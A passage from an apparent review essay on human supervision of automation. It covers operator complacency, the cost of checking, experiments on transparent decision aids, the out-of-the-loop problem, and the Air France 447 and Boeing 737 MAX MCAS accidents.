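| Transparent display, reliable aid | 1% | 1% | 9.6 s | 6 s | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but the operator overtrusts the aid | 1% | 0.5% | 9.6 s | 6 s | Yes | No |
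| Transparent display that repeats 7 in 8 of the errors it used to reveal | 1% | 1% | 1.2 s | 6 s | No | Yes, if unaware |

The overtrusting operator stops checking because they expect a check to save only 4.8 seconds. The operator with a plain display and a reliable aid does not check either, so both miss every error, but only the overtrusting operator is complacent. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know how often the automation really fails and how long a check would have taken.

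With these numbers, quicker checks affect the decision to check much more than trust does. An operator with the plain display should check only if at least one recommendation in 12 is likely to be wrong, whereas one in 160 is enough with the transparent display. Trust would have to rise a great deal to cancel out that difference, which could happen if the aid's errors were rare enough. But when the display repeats most of the aid's errors, as in the last row, even a six-second check is not worth making.

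Merritt and colleagues say complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, particularly when nothing explains the aid's behaviour. They also cite a finding that people who trusted automation more tended to monitor it less effectively. Gegoff and colleagues' participants seemed to reject fewer wrong recommendations when a highly transparent Recommender was also highly reliable, which fits the idea that reliability discourages people from using the information they are shown.

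### How often to look at a running process

An operator who watches a process has to choose how often to look, because no recommendation arrives to prompt a check. Suppose each look costs C, failures begin at random at a rate of λ per hour, and every hour in which a failure goes unnoticed costs a. If the operator looks every T hours, a failure begins on average halfway between two looks, so it goes unnoticed for T/2. Then:

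cost per hour = C/T + λ × a × T/2

Looking more often raises the first part and lowers the second. The total is lowest when:

T = √(2C / (λ × a))

Suppose a look takes 10 seconds and each hour of unnoticed failure loses an hour of production. The operator should look about every 14 minutes if there is one failure every 10 hours, and about every 45 minutes if there is one every 100 hours. So when failures become ten times rarer, the operator should still look about a third as often as before. An operator who cut their looks to a tenth, or one every two hours and 20 minutes, would be complacent even though failures had become rare. A display that made each look four times quicker would halve the best interval.

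These calculations set a standard, but operators are not assumed to do them in their heads. Wickens uses a model called SEEV (salience, effort, expectancy and value) to predict where people actually look. People look more at a display that stands out, that they expect to change, or that matters to their task, and less at one that takes effort to reach. Expectancy, value and effort correspond roughly to the chance of an error, the loss and the burden of checking. Salience has no counterpart in the standard, because a flashing symbol attracts the eye whether or not it is worth looking at. Wickens notes that people rarely look at displays that change little and sit off to one side, even when they value the information. The tank's valve position, shown on a panel to the operator's left, would be an example.

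Operators sometimes miss a check because their attention lapses, rather than because they decide to skip it. For example, an operator may intend to look every 14 minutes but miss a look while thinking about something else. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* treats complacency as a possible link between such lapses and mind wandering.

### RoboLeader

The US Army ran experiments with RoboLeader, the agent in the convoy task that Bhaskara reviewed, to test whether people are less complacent when an agent explains its reasons. Icons on a map mark possible trouble ahead, such as a threat, fog or heavy traffic. As the convoy approaches, RoboLeader suggests a detour, and a commander sends messages saying whether the trouble is real or has cleared. If it has cleared, the participant should reject the detour.

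In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues made this hard to track. A message arrived about every 30 seconds, and some were meant for other units. Participants also answered 18 questions per mission and searched camera feeds for hostile targets. Each of the 60 participants completed three half-hour missions, with 18 suggestions in all, six of which were wrong. The researchers dismissed another three people who fell asleep. In the first experiment, participants had information about the current route only, although they knew that the detour was at least as safe.

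One group of 20 saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw the reason for it, and a third saw the reason and the time RoboLeader had received the information.

| | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Correct suggestions rejected, of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct rejection rate | 46% | 81% | 56% |
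| d′, calculated from the averages | 1.36 | 2.21 | 1.68 |
| Seconds taken to accept a wrong suggestion | 8.0 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| Combined usability and trust score | 62.8 | 56.3 | 62.5 |

Participants who saw the reason rejected far more wrong suggestions and almost no additional correct ones. The Recommender experiments mostly did not find this benefit to failure detection. Seeing the reason likely helped because it made checking easier. A participant who reads that RoboLeader's suggestion is meant to avoid fog has to remember only what the commander said about fog. Without the reason, the participant has to go back over everything.

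Wright and colleagues describe the suggestion-only group's handling of wrong advice as no better than chance. That is a little harsh, because the group accepted 93% of correct suggestions and only 54% of wrong ones, so it could tell them apart to some extent. But its members varied widely. Six of them accepted all six wrong suggestions, compared with two people in the rest of the experiment. These six may have adopted a policy of accepting everything, which would be hard to defend for an agent that was wrong a third of the time. However, they faced no penalty for losing a convoy, since they received course credit or $15 an hour however they performed.

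Adding the time of the report undid most of the benefit. The researchers had predicted this reversal, which makes it more convincing, but they had expected too much information to cause it. In her dissertation on the same experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) reports that access to the agent's reasoning did not increase workload. She attributes the reversal to the ambiguity of the extra detail.

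"Complacency" may not be the right name for what happened in the third group. Participants who checked the commander's messages, worried about the age of the report and then guessed wrongly would have scored exactly like participants who never checked. The researchers also looked at decision times, on the theory that a complacent person decides quickly. When participants accepted wrong advice, those who saw only the reason did so fastest, which would suggest they were the most complacent, yet they made the fewest such mistakes. Decision time is therefore a poor guide here. The trust ratings fit better, because the group that caught the most errors gave RoboLeader the lowest average score, as we would expect if its members had noticed how often the agent was wrong.

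In the second experiment, participants also had information about the detour. Seeing the agent's reasons now had little effect on complacent behaviour, perhaps because people who could compare both routes needed an explanation less. Adding the time of the report again appeared to encourage complacency, with participants performing worse and deciding faster. According to Wright, the extra route information led participants to reject more of RoboLeader's suggestions than in the first experiment. However, it made no difference to complacent behaviour among those who saw the reason without the time. Individual differences also mattered much more than before.

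Together, the experiments support showing an agent's reason when operators have little information of their own. They also support leaving out details that operators cannot act on. Telling participants that a report was 40 minutes old would probably have been more useful if they could have requested a new one.

### When transparency reduces checking

Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) measured checking more directly in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*. Participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with the help of a decision aid, as in the Recommender experiments. They could verify the advice with a calculator, but each use cost them money. One group had a more transparent aid than the other.

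Greater transparency reduced use of the calculator. The more transparent display may have already shown participants what they would otherwise have used the calculator to find out, in which case using it less was sensible. Defining complacency as less verification would still count this as complacency. If participants had simply become careless, their decisions should have been less accurate, but the researchers report only that transparency did not improve accuracy. Loft and colleagues count the drop in verification as a benefit because it came with faster decisions.

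This result is only partly reassuring, because decisions did not improve, as they should have if the display had been a better check than the calculator. Participants may have replaced one moderately good check with another that took no effort. That is efficient while the display is accurate, but it makes them more dependent on the display, since a calculation from the original figures can expose an error that the aid's display repeats.

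### What eye tracking adds

Eye tracking can partly distinguish operators who failed to look from those who looked but failed to understand. For example, the infrequent glances that Bagheri and Jamieson recorded are much better evidence of complacency than missed failures alone. Wickens reports that people look at a process less when automation does more of the work.

Eye tracking can't fully establish what people notice, because they can look straight at something without taking it in. Wright and colleagues note that long fixations usually indicate deeper thought, but studies of vigilance have also linked them to boredom and daydreaming. They recorded their participants' eyes 120 times a second, but used the number and length of fixations and pupil size to estimate workload. A record of who had read the commander's messages before accepting a detour would have addressed complacency more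 directly.

For the Recommender, Tatasciore and colleagues suggest either eye tracking or a display that hides information until the participant uncovers it. The second method is cheaper and shows exactly what the participant asked to see, but uncovering information takes more effort than glancing at it. By the rule for checking, participants should therefore check less than they would with an ordinary screen.

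### Getting operators to use the information

If a check is worth making but operators skip it, designers can try to change what operators believe about the errors or the losses. Designers can also let operators choose when to get more information, in the hope that people pay more attention to what they have asked for.

In their two 2025 experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues let participants choose between the Recommender's low- and high-transparency displays on some missions. The high-transparency display did not slow them down and added little clutter, yet they chose it on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Choices varied widely between people. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never chose the high-transparency display and 12 chose it every time.

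Participants were no better at telling right advice from wrong when they could choose the display than when either display was always on. They did accept more correct recommendations than with the low display. In the first experiment they accepted 91% of them, compared with 92% when the high display was always on, even though they opened it on well under half of missions. Occasional use of the high display is apparently enough to get most of its help with accepting good advice, but no amount of use significantly helped participants reject bad advice.

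How participants chose may explain part of this. In the first experiment, they rated each mission's difficulty from 1 to 10 before seeing the advice. Missions on which they then chose the high display had an average rating of 5.5, compared with 3.9 for the others. Difficulty is a reasonable guide to when a person needs help with the decision, but not necessarily to when the Recommender has left out a storm. An operator who opens the display only for missions that look hard will miss errors in missions that look easy. Tatasciore and colleagues could not test whether opening the display helped on the missions where people chose it, because those missions were probably harder to begin with.

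An earlier study they cite had a more encouraging result for self-selection. Participants who could request more information did so on 68% of trials. They decided faster and trusted the aid more than participants who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, and their accuracy was similar. Self-selection may therefore save time compared with compulsory reading without necessarily helping people catch more errors.

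Raising the stakes has worked better, though not consistently. In Loft and colleagues' experiment, participants lost more money for wrong choices on high-risk missions. They used the calculator more and rejected more wrong advice on these missions, as the rule for checking predicts when the possible loss is larger. They also reported a higher workload, which the researchers thought acceptable given the improvement.

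Tatasciore and colleagues used the same payment method in their first experiment and found that risk affected neither accuracy nor the choice of display. Participants chose high transparency on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones. The researchers doubt that participants failed to notice the risk, since the instructions explained its effect on their bonus. One difference is that Loft and colleagues' participants had to pay to use a separate tool for verifying advice, so the stakes gave them a reason to spend the money. Tatasciore and colleagues' participants chose a display before seeing the recommendation, which is not quite a decision to check it.

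Designers can label the decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences, even though they usually can't change those consequences. Loft and colleagues' results suggest that such labels could direct operators' checking to where it is most useful. The labels have to be accurate, because marking every decision as high risk would give operators no reason to check one more than another.

Training can correct an operator's idea of how often the automation fails. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some participants encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while the others learned only that the aid could be wrong. Verifying a diagnosis required opening certain information, and after training the researchers recorded how much of it participants opened, so they did not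 have to infer complacency from mistakes.

People who had experienced failures checked more, although participants in general still did not verify the aid's diagnoses fully. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked less. Full verification required participants to open everything relevant, and by the expected-value rule some of those checks might not have been worth the time. The difference between the groups does not depend on that standard, however, and it suggests that experiencing a failure affects people's checking more than only hearing about one.

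This kind of training is most useful for operators whose automation rarely fails, because they are unlikely to experience failures at work. But a simulator session must include many failures to be worth running, so operators may overestimate how often the automation fails. An operator who believed that a 1% error rate was 10% would waste time on checks or stop using a good aid. Trainers can reduce this risk by also telling operators the real failure rate, and by choosing failures that a check of the available displays would have caught.

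## Recovering control after automation fails

Detecting a failure helps only if the operator still has time to recover. Recovery often means doing by hand a job that the automation has done for months.

### The stages of recovery

Recovery has five steps: noticing the failure, diagnosing it, deciding what to do, acting, and stabilising the process. It succeeds if:

noticing + diagnosing + deciding + acting + stabilising < time available

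Operators have from the start of the failure until damage becomes unavoidable to recover control. If the water tank's level sensor sticks just above the target level, a full tank runs dry in 50 minutes. The times in the table are invented, but they show how a display could affect each step.

| Step | What a display can supply | Minutes with plain display | Minutes with transparent display |
|---|---|---|---|
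| Noticing | An alert that the level and the flows disagree | 36 | 5 |
| Diagnosing | What has stopped and what still works: a doubtful level sensor, a sound valve and sound flow meters | 10 | 4 |
| Deciding | How close the limits are: the minutes of water left | 2 | 1 |
| Acting | A manual valve control beside the controller's last normal setting | 1 | 1 |
| Stabilising | Feed and draw side by side, so that the operator can match them | 5 | 2 |
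| Total | | 54 | 13 |

The plain display shows a normal level throughout, so the operator learns of the failure only when a passing colleague looks into the tank. The tank runs dry four minutes before the operator finishes the recovery. Noticing the failure sooner accounts for about three quarters of the time the transparent display saves. But a display that sped up only the other four steps would still prevent the tank from running dry, with six minutes to spare. Experimenters who time recovery from the start of a failure therefore can't tell whether a display helped people notice the failure or deal with it.

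A display needs a short history to show what the automation was last doing. In this failure, the controller's final action was to shut the valve, which the operator should not copy. The operator needs to see the 40% setting that the controller held before the sensor stuck. If the controller had been masking a leak, the history would also show how much extra water it had been adding.

Acting before diagnosing the fault is sensible when a safe holding action exists and the operator knows what it is. An operator who sets the valve to 40% as soon as the readings stop making sense will stop the level from falling, and can then look for the fault without time pressure.

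### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected, soon followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight control computers switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle and lost lift. It fell into the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

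An alarm alerted the crew to the disconnection, but they struggled to diagnose the problem. The cockpit displayed messages about functions that had stopped, including the autopilot and the stall protection, but no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed, which was the problem that linked them. The pilots soon remarked that they had lost reliable speed readings, but they did not reach a diagnosis they could act on. At one point they seem to have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast.

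The engines, the controls and the instruments that show pitch and bank all still worked, and pilots without airspeed can keep an A330 flying safely by holding a known pitch and thrust. This is the equivalent of setting the valve to 40%. The aircraft was in level flight when the autopilot disconnected and needed no urgent correction. The crew had plenty of time at first, but the pilot's inputs used up most of the margin within about a minute.

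The displays also gave the pilots little help in judging how close they were to the limit. They had no instrument showing the angle at which the wings met the air, so the stall warning reached them mainly as a sound. Later, the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers rejected the data, and the warning stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose was the right response, but when a pilot did so, the data became valid again and the warning came back.

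A display reading "airspeed unreliable, pitch and thrust normal, stall protection off" would have given the crew most of the information they needed, but it might not have saved them. The stall warning sounded for most of a minute before it first stopped, and neither pilot mentioned it, so they could have failed to respond to a correct message too.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

Pilots who had been flying by hand would probably have known the aircraft's normal pitch and thrust from the previous few minutes. Researchers call the lack of such knowledge, and the poor performance that results, the out-of-the-loop problem. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris defined it in a 1995 paper as the loss of one or more levels of situation awareness.

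The three levels roughly match the early steps of recovery. An operator who has stopped perceiving the process will be slow to notice a failure. One who perceives the process without understanding it will struggle to diagnose the failure, and one who cannot anticipate what comes next will not know how quickly to decide. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering* gives the 1992 airliner crash near Mont Sainte-Odile in France as an example of lost understanding. The crew had selected the wrong units for their descent, which made it much steeper than they expected. The selector button showed the unit, but the display did not.

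The same review cites experiments in which air traffic controllers who passively watched traffic were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft and took longer to answer questions about the traffic. In a laboratory study by Wickens and Kessel, people removed from control of a system responded to problems more slowly and less accurately.

Endsley and Kiris thought that a medium degree of automation might avoid the problem by keeping operators involved in the task. Transparent interfaces instead leave the automation unchanged and are meant to keep operators informed. A display can address lost awareness but not lost practice. Experiments on recovery often fail to separate the two, because people who use more automation usually also get less practice.

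### The lumberjack effect

If automation takes people out of the loop, more of it should make recovery harder. Wickens named this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. A higher degree of automation should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but worsen performance when it fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested this prediction in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which they describe in a later paper, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

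Few of the 18 experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and again by performance, treating two conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then correlated the two rankings. The correlation is +1 if performance improves with every increase in automation and −1 if it worsens with every increase.

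More automation was associated with better routine performance (average correlation 0.51) but worse performance after people had to return to manual control (−0.34). Situation awareness also fell as automation increased, though only weakly (−0.29). The decline in manual performance after a failure seemed much greater in experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses actions, where the correlation was −0.90.

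That last figure appears to depend on only two experiments. The details of one, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), show how much the ranking method can conceal. In this experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Each fault set off an alarm, and the students had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected system by hand for the minute the repair took. One group of 14 worked without an aid. A second group had an aid that diagnosed the fault, a third had one that also listed the necessary actions, and a fourth had one that carried out the actions once the participant confirmed them.

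After a day of training, all participants completed five 40-minute blocks, each with six matched faults. The aided groups worked manually in the first block, had their aids in the next three and lost them in the fifth. While the aids were available, participants using the most automated one identified faults fastest, taking 21 seconds compared with 28 seconds for those using the other two.

Manzey and colleagues found no sign that any of the aids made people worse at diagnosis afterwards. Participants identified as many faults correctly in the fifth block as in the first, and did so faster, probably because of practice. The only sign of harm was in how long the oxygen level stayed outside its target range. That time fell considerably from the first block to the last in the groups with the two less automated aids, but rose slightly in the group with the most automated aid. The difference was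 significant when the researchers combined the two less automated groups, but they called the evidence weak.

The meta-analysis records the same result as a correlation of −0.82, because the most automated aid ranks last and the other two tie. The formula would give the same value whether the difference was one second or one hour. The average of −0.34 is therefore reasonable evidence that more automation tends to make recovery worse, but it does not measure how much worse.

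The Manzey result may also have little to do with situation awareness. Only the most automated aid controlled the oxygen system for its users, so they missed two hours of practice that everyone else got. The experimenters also removed the aids between blocks, so the change did not take anyone by surprise. If missed practice caused the drop in performance, a more transparent display would probably not have prevented it.

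At the end of the fourth block of the experiment, each aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 participants with an aid, 18 followed it, whereas only one of the 14 working by hand misdiagnosed the same fault. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while participants who caught the error slowed down. They seem to have glanced at the evidence or explained it away, and a display that only made the same readings visible would not have helped them.

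Onnasch and colleagues checked whether automation failures harmed performance less in experiments with clearer displays of the automated process. They found no relationship, but they had too few experiments to rule one out.

### The objection from realistic plant studies

Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that 14 of the 18 experiments used only students. They argued that the lumberjack effect might hold for tasks that students can learn in a few hours but not for work in a power station. In the other four studies, which included airline pilots, air traffic controllers and military personnel, they found little sign of the predicted pattern.

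This is a fair warning about generalising but weaker evidence against the effect, because only one of those four studies, the one with air traffic controllers, has a return-to-manual performance figure in their table. That figure was zero, meaning the controllers' performance did not differ significantly between degrees of automation.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed nuclear crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. The predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although under the lumberjack effect it should have fallen.

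Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the effect. Their most serious objection was that the automation, a computerised procedure system, never failed. Instead, a relief valve in the plant had failed to close. They thought it plausible that a highly automated aid would help operators manage a plant fault as long as the aid itself worked properly.

They also questioned the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Only eight crews took part, which may be too few to reveal a difference. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine and failure performance. The operators' own ratings showed more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and Wickens and colleagues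 thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight.

The objection about the valve seems right, since the procedure system did what the crews needed. Jamieson and Skraaning's result is still useful, because faults in the plant are a large part of what control room operators handle, and for these the experiment gives no reason to fear more automated procedures. However, it does not show how well the same crews would cope if the procedure system crashed halfway through or skipped a step.

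The system's displays may also have kept crews well informed about each step. If so, the absence of a drawback would be evidence in favour of transparency. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the researchers varied the automation and did not compare transparent displays with opaque ones.

### Missed conflicts in air traffic control

A more recent laboratory study, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), tested 204 students, enough to measure a moderate drop in performance. In a simulated air traffic control task, the students accepted aircraft entering their sector, handed off those leaving, and prevented conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that would pass too close together.

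Half the participants used a lower degree of automation, which highlighted every pair of aircraft flying towards the same point at the same altitude. Some of these pairs would conflict and others would narrowly miss, so participants had to judge each pair and step in when necessary. The other half used a higher degree of automation, which resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Over three half-hour sessions, both versions handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed the same six without warning.

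Participants with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts that it missed, but they did not resolve significantly fewer of them. In 12.1 seconds, an aircraft flying at 510 knots, a typical speed in the simulation, covers about 1.7 nautical miles, or a third of the five-nautical-mile minimum separation.

The 12.1 seconds include the time taken to notice the conflict, judge it and act. People who had to judge highlighted pairs all session were probably already looking at converging aircraft when the automation missed one, so noticing the conflict may account for much of the delay. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness or record where participants looked, so they could not test this.

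Every three minutes, participants also rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. When someone's workload was one point above their own average, their odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of about 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.4. The odds were better when trust was higher than usual, which is surprising if trust leads to complacency. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that participants' trust rose as they learned to predict what the automation would do. An earlier study by the same group found that rising trust slowed responses, but this study did not reproduce that result, so neither finding about trust is a firm basis for design.

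The workload result is a reason to be cautious about adding information to transparent displays. If the extra information raises an operator's workload, the operator could become more likely to miss the failure it was meant to reveal.

Griffiths and colleagues varied the degree of automation but not its transparency, so they found a drawback that transparency might reduce but didn't test whether it does. They could test this by giving all participants the version that resolves conflicts and showing half of them which pairs of aircraft it had checked. A pair it had overlooked would then stand out before the aircraft came close.

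### Displays for recovery

According to a NASA presentation, highly automated systems cause greater problems when they fail, but transparency can reduce these problems by supporting situation awareness. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Nuclear crews responded faster to plant upsets when displays showed the activity of small automatic devices, and air traffic controllers with a side view of their traffic coped better the first time an aid gave a wrong recommendation. Neither result shows whether people noticed the problem sooner or recovered from it better, and neither group had to take over a continuous task that the automation had stopped performing.

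Flight-envelope displays come closer to providing what the crew of Air France 447 lacked. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it flies safely, and many modern aircraft have automation that stops pilots from leaving it. *Flight Envelope Information-Augmented Display for Enhanced Pilot Situation Awareness* (Ackerman, Seefeldt and colleagues) presents a display that shows pilots both these limits and what the automation is doing. The same group of researchers, from the University of Illinois and NASA, also wrote *Automation Situation Awareness Display for a Flight Envelope Protection System* (Trujillo, Kirlik and colleagues, 2017).

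Kirlik, Ackerman and colleagues (2015), in *Inverting the Human/Automation Equation to Support Situation Awareness*, describe a main flight display where yellow lines mark a soft limit, which calls for care, and a hard limit, which the protection system enforces. The line at the hard limit turns red once the aircraft passes the soft limit. The limits apply to airspeed, pitch, bank, load and the angle at which the wings meet the air.

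A separate panel shows the pilot's control inputs. A square represents the full range of movement of the control yoke, and a grey area inside it marks the inputs that are safe at that moment. A blue marker shows the pilot's input, and a green one shows the nearest safe input. The markers overlap while the pilot stays in the grey area. If the pilot pulls back too far, the blue marker leaves the area, while the green one stays at its edge and shows the input the aircraft follows. In earlier trials without this panel, pilots felt hindered by the protection system because they could not see why the aircraft was not following their inputs.

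The panel may help recovery most when the protection is off. It still shows the safe inputs, and a red halo appears around the blue marker if the pilot goes outside them. A pilot can therefore see that the protection has stopped, how close the limits are and which way to move the controls. But false airspeed readings like those on Air France 447 could put some of the limits in the wrong place, and a failure of the computer that calculates them could remove the display along with the protection.

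Kirlik and colleagues planned an experiment in which licensed pilots would fly ten wind-shear scenarios in each of three configurations: a standard display without protection, the new display without protection, and the new display with protection. They intended to count losses of control and departures from the envelope, and expected pilots to recover faster with the new design. Comparing the two configurations without protection would isolate the effect of the display. But no configuration combined protection with the standard display, so the experiment could not show whether seeing the automation's actions helps pilots work with it. Recovering from wind shear, an external disturbance, also differs from taking over from automation that has just failed.

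In NASA's *Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Maneuvering Envelope Information for Situational Awareness*, airline crews flew difficult approaches and landings in a full-motion simulator with maneuvering limits marked on the main flight display. The results suggested that the markings could significantly improve situation awareness, which should help crews recover control but is not a measure of recovery.

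Forces on the control stick can also alert pilots to flight limits. Pilots don't have to read these cues and can respond immediately, but they may not know why the stick is pushing back, as de Rooij, Van Baelen and colleagues note in *Supplementing Haptic Feedback in Flight Envelope Protection Through Visual Display Indications*. They developed symbols for the flight display to explain the forces. Combining the two is sensible for recovery, since the force can guide the pilot's first action while the symbols help with diagnosis.

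Very few studies have directly tested whether transparency helps people recover from an automation failure. A good test would alert every participant to the failure at the same moment, as a takeover request does in an automated car, so that differences in noticing it could not affect the result. Participants would have the same automation and the same prior manual practice, and only their displays would differ. The experimenters would record how long participants took to diagnose the failure correctly, whether their first action was right, and how long the process took to stabilize.

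## How the Boeing 737 MAX hid a control function from its pilots

Three flights of the Boeing 737 MAX show how different crews coped with much the same failure. On the evening of 28 October 2018, a bad sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight control function that the Lion Air crew had never heard of, but they landed safely. The next morning, the same aircraft took off from Jakarta with another crew, as flight 610, and crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. By then Boeing had told airlines about MCAS.

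### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. This made the nose more likely to keep rising in a steep climb. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like the older models.

MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. A small vane on each side of the nose measures this angle. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on flight 610, MCAS ran in one of two flight control computers and used only the vane on that computer's side. If the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and the angle was too high for the aircraft's speed, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

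In a genuine steep climb, the nose would drop, the reading would fall and MCAS would return the stabiliser to its earlier position. When the vane was faulty, the reading stayed high however far the nose dropped. Pilots could interrupt MCAS by using switches on the control wheel to adjust (trim) the stabiliser. But this also reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilot released the switches.

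Boeing assumed that pilots would fully undo each nose-down push by MCAS. Pilots read the stabiliser's position in units, with lower numbers meaning more nose-down. On the Ethiopian flight, the first push moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units in nine seconds, or 0.28 units per second. With the flaps retracted, the pilots' switches moved it more slowly, at about 0.20 units per second on Lion Air flight 610. A pilot therefore had to trim for about 1.4 seconds to undo each second of MCAS trim, and any shortfall remained when the next push began.

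Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS either. On earlier 737s, pulling back cut off any automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this cut-off while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling the nose up. Pilots had no way of knowing that their natural reaction to a dropping nose would not stop the trim while MCAS was active.

### The two Lion Air flights

Engineers in Denpasar had replaced the aircraft's left vane on 28 October, but the new one read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. On both flights, the left control column started shaking around lift-off to warn of a stall, and the pilots saw alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. They saw no alert that the vanes disagreed. Boeing had intended every MAX to have this alert, but the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which Lion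 Air had not chosen.

The first crew had a third pilot in the cockpit, and an engineer had briefed them about the new vane. The captain compared the displays, realised his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. He noticed that the stabiliser moved by itself a few seconds after the first officer stopped trimming. After this happened three times, he treated the problem as a runaway stabiliser, a fault with a memorised procedure, and disconnected the trim motor with two cutout switches. When he briefly reconnected the motor, the nose-down trim came back, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

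On flight 610, MCAS first activated about two minutes after lift-off, when the flaps finished retracting. The captain soon called for the flaps to be extended again, which happened to disable MCAS for nearly three minutes. The crew then retracted the flaps without any recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed at once. Pilots who knew that MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted would have had good reason to keep them extended.

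Over the next five minutes, the captain countered 21 pushes and kept the aircraft at around 5,000 feet while the first officer looked for and read the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The captain's trimming masked the fault from the first officer, much as the tank controller masks a leak. He then handed over control without mentioning how much he had been trimming, and KNKT could not determine whether he realised it himself.

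In the last minute, MCAS pushed the nose down for 23 seconds in four bursts. The first officer needed about 32 seconds of nose-up trim to undo this but applied only ten. The stabiliser went from 5.4 units to 0.3, and he could not hold the nose up even by pulling with more than 100 pounds of force.

The trim wheels beside the pilots turn whenever the stabiliser moves, so MCAS had a visible effect in the cockpit. However, another automatic function, speed trim, also turns the wheels during a normal climb, so their movement gave the pilots no reason to suspect a function that their manual did not mention.

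### The Ethiopian flight

Ethiopia's official report, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), describes a larger sensor error. Shortly after lift-off, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right vane's never exceeded 15.3. MCAS pushed the nose down once the flaps were up and the autopilot had disconnected. The captain trimmed the nose back up for two seconds, MCAS pushed it down again, and he trimmed for nine more. The first officer then twice suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. They disconnected the trim motor within about 38 seconds of MCAS's first push.

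This stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser at 2.3 units, half its value before the first push. To restore that value, the captain would have needed to trim for about 12 more seconds before disconnecting the motor, at the rate measured on flight 610. The engines were still near take-off thrust, and the aircraft soon exceeded its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The first officer tried the hand wheel and reported that it was not working. At such speeds, air loads on the tail can make the wheel extremely hard to turn.

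The pilots pulled back on their control columns for two and a half minutes, often together, and then reconnected the trim motor. They trimmed nose-up only briefly. Five seconds later MCAS commanded nose-down trim for the fourth and last time, and the aircraft dived.

| | Lion Air, 28 October | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had Boeing disclosed MCAS? | No | No | Yes |
| Difference between the vanes | About 21° | About 21° | Up to 59° |
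| Cutout switches | Used after three pushes | Not used | Used after two pushes |
| Trimming by hand wheel | Worked | Not tried | Did not work |
| Outcome | Landed | 189 deaths | 157 deaths |

Pilots could recover without knowing about MCAS, and knowing about it did not ensure that they would. In November 2018, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that a false reading could cause repeated nose-down trim, and told crews to use the runaway stabiliser procedure. The FAA's directive mentioned only in a note that pilots could relieve the control forces with electric trim before disconnecting the trim motor. The Ethiopian captain's last simulator check was four weeks before the first crash, so he had probably read about the problem but never practised trimming, controlling speed and ignoring a false stall warning all at once.

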